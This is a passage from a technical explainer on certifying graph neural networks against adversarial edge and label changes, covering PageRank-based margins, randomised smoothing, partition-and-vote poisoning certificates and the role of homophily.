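A small neural network first gives each node v a score Hᵥ꜀ for every class c, using only the node's own features. Now imagine a walker that starts at the target t. At each step it jumps back to t with probability α, and otherwise follows a random edge. The share of time it spends at node v is the PageRank weight πₜ(v), and the target's final score for a class is the average of all nodes' scores with these weights. (Bojchevski and Günnemann use α for the probability of following an edge, so their setting of 0.85 is 0.15 here.)

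If the network predicts class y, its margin over another class c is

m(t) = Σᵥ πₜ(v) · (Hᵥᵧ − Hᵥ꜀)

The worst-case margin m\*(t) is the smallest value of this sum over all graphs the attacker may produce. If it is positive for every other class c, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The scores H stay fixed because the attack happens after training, so the attacker can only steer the walker towards nodes whose scores favour c.

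The defender specifies which edges an attacker could add or remove. A local budget limits the changes at each node, and a global budget limits the total. Even 100 uncertain edges allow 2¹⁰⁰ graphs, too many to check one by one. With local budgets only, an algorithm called policy iteration still finds the exact minimum:

1. Start with any set of edge changes.
2. Calculate how much a walk from each node would favour class y over c.
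3. At each node, choose the changes that lower the margin most, up to the local budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choice stays the same.

This works because a change at one node doesn't use up any other node's budget. The same changes are the worst for every target, so the algorithm needs only one run per ordered pair of classes, or 42 runs for seven classes.

Under a global budget, changes made at one node leave fewer for the others, and Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that this makes the problem computationally hard. They instead solve an easier problem that gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound still proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive.

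A simple case shows how the guarantee depends on the length of the walks. Suppose all links stay within a class, and every node's score favours its own class by 1. The attacker adds links to the other class at every node in the target's class, until a share f of each node's links is false. The target's margin becomes

(α − (1 − α)f) / (α + (1 − α)f)

It is positive only if f is below α/(1 − α), the reciprocal of the filter's stability constant:

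| Return probability α | Average steps | False links withstood at every node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | under 11% |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | under 18% |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | under 43% |
| 0.50 | 1 | any share below 100% |

If every node has three genuine links and α = 0.15, one false link per node is enough to change the prediction. An attacker who could change only the target's own links would need five false links, assuming no walk leads back to the target. Longer walks make the target more exposed to changes elsewhere in the graph.

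Experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer agree with this. Raising the return probability significantly increased the share of certified nodes and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. The share was also much higher when the attacker could only remove edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann present most certified shares as curves, but they report that training the network to keep its worst-case margins large raised the share on Citeseer by about 13% at the budget used in training. This training also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training loss.

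The certified shares depend heavily on the budget rule, which allowed more changes to nodes with more neighbours. At the setting used for robust training, the rule allowed each node up to one change fewer than its number of neighbours. At a weaker setting, it allowed no changes to nodes with five or fewer neighbours, which are usually the easiest targets. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) later extended the certificate to attack budgets that weight edge insertions and deletions differently.

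### Voting over random graphs

Randomised smoothing can certify any graph neural network. Despite its name, it is unrelated to low-pass filtering, because it averages predictions over random graphs instead of features over neighbours. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, randomly edit the edges in many copies of a graph, classify the target in each copy and take the majority vote. Suppose each copy loses every edge with probability 0.9 and gains none. If an attacker adds six edges, 0.9⁶ = 53% of the copies contain none of them and are just like copies of the clean graph. If 98% of the clean copies vote for the correct class, then at least 52% of the attacked copies do too, so the majority vote doesn't change. By a similar calculation, the same vote withstands 30 deletions. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original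 network. In their experiments it holds with 99% confidence, because it relies on a sample of copies.

Bojchevski and colleagues use separate probabilities for inserting and deleting edges because graphs are sparse. Flipping every possible edge with 1% probability would add about 28 random edges per node to Cora-ML, whose nodes have six neighbours on average. Even with separate probabilities, insertions were the hardest changes to certify. APPNP was more robust to edge changes than the GCN and GAT, but Bojchevski and colleagues considered none of the three reliable. Zhu and colleagues also used random edits to certify networks, and found that those that process a node's own features separately had better guarantees but somewhat lower accuracy.

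### Guarantees for a poisoned graph

The certificates above assume that the attacker acts after training. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, cover attacks before training by splitting the graph:

1. A fixed rule assigns each edge to one of k groups, based only on the features of its two endpoints.
2. The defender trains a separate network on each group of edges, with all the nodes and labels.
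3. The k networks vote on the class of each node.

An inserted or deleted edge affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two. Apart from a small correction for ties, the prediction is therefore safe against r edge changes if

r ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

If 600 of 800 networks vote for one class and 150 for the runner-up, the prediction withstands about 225 changes anywhere in the graph.

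The scheme comes from image classification, where there is enough data to split. Graphs are much sparser. Dividing the 7,981 edges of Cora-ML among 800 groups leaves each network about ten edges for 2,810 nodes. With more than about 30 groups, the vote was less accurate than an MLP.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore add artificial edges. Within each group, a first network predicts every node's class. The method joins the pairs of nodes that this network most confidently assigns to the same class. A second network then trains on the graph with these added edges. No information passes between groups, so the proof still holds.

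With these edges, the vote was about 76% accurate on the clean graph, whether the networks were GCNs, GATs or APPNPs. Certified accuracy starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. The MLP reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, so a vote with 76% accuracy can lose only two points there before the MLP offers the better guarantee. The margin is larger on Cora, where the MLP reached 67.8%. An earlier certificate of this type, PGNNCert (2025), did worse than the MLP at every budget on the networks compared.

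The budgets are also small compared with those in the attack experiments. Even if all 800 networks agree, the certificate covers at most 400 changes, or 5% of Cora-ML's edges. Covering the 25% often used with Metattack would take almost 4,000 groups.

It is also unclear how much the original edges contribute. The other networks in the comparison got a second round of training on their own confident predictions, but the MLP did not. An MLP that built artificial edges from its own predictions would be just as immune to edge changes and might narrow the gap.

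Gosch, Chen and colleagues also tested the vote on edge changes optimised against a single GCN, and these changes had little effect. Nobody has yet developed an adaptive attack on the vote, but the certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy against any such attack within its budget.

### False labels and long walks

The same method can protect against false training labels by splitting the labels instead of the edges. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each network has only about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote's accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN. The method therefore spreads each group's labels through the graph by repeating

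S ← 0.9 · PS + 0.1 · Y

where Y contains the group's known labels and S the estimated class scores. This is the personalised PageRank filter with α = 0.1, applied to labels. The most confident scores become additional labels, and a network trained on these adds more. This restored clean accuracy to about 80%. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% when an attacker could change 5% of the labels, and 36.2% at 10%.

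The exact certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues, which applies to infinitely wide networks, also shows that edges help when labels are false. They trained on 20 labels from the two largest classes of Cora-ML and allowed one label to be false. Certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP and 22.7% for the MLP. Giving the graph more weight improved robustness up to intermediate attack budgets and reduced it at higher ones.

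A filter with a long reach can therefore strengthen a guarantee against false labels, because genuine edges bring in evidence from many other nodes. But Bojchevski and Günnemann found that shorter walks give stronger guarantees against false edges.

### How much homophily the guarantees need

In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, nodes were easier to certify when more of the nodes within two steps shared their class. The margin is an average over the nodes a walker visits, so it is largest when those nodes all favour the same class. Sabanayagam and colleagues likewise found on synthetic graphs that higher homophily improved guarantees against false labels, except at large attack budgets.

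To measure how much homophily their method needs, Gosch, Chen and colleagues generated graphs of 774 nodes and varied the share of same-class edges from 0% to 100%. The certificates for both edges and labels began to help at about 60% and gave strong results above 70%, a level that Cora exceeds at 81%.

These thresholds do not transfer directly to Cora. The synthetic graphs had Cora's average class size, so 774 nodes correspond to two classes, while Cora has seven. At h = 0.6 with two equally large classes, a neighbour is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a node's own class as from the other. With seven classes, it is nine times as likely to come from the node's own class as from any particular other class. A seven-class graph might therefore need less homophily.

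The thresholds also reflect how the method fills in missing edges and labels. In a two-class graph where every edge joins different classes, a neighbour's class determines the node's own. But the method joins nodes with the same predicted class and spreads labels to neighbours, so it fills in such a graph incorrectly. Gosch, Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting and voting could work on heterophilous graphs if the missing edges and labels were filled in differently.

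On homophilous graphs, the attacker and the defender both rely on homophily. A false neighbour can mislead a network because genuine neighbours are usually informative. Genuine neighbours also produce the large margins and clear votes that certificates require. If edges carried no information about class, a network could safely ignore them, but it could then guarantee no more than an MLP.

An attack that lowers homophily can therefore also weaken the guarantee. Adding 25% more edges, all heterophilous, would lower Cora's h to 0.65, which is between the two thresholds measured on the synthetic graphs. A poisoning certificate computed on the altered graph would still be valid, and if the changes were within its budget, it would prove that the clean graph gives the same prediction. But that budget would probably be smaller because the votes would be less decisive.
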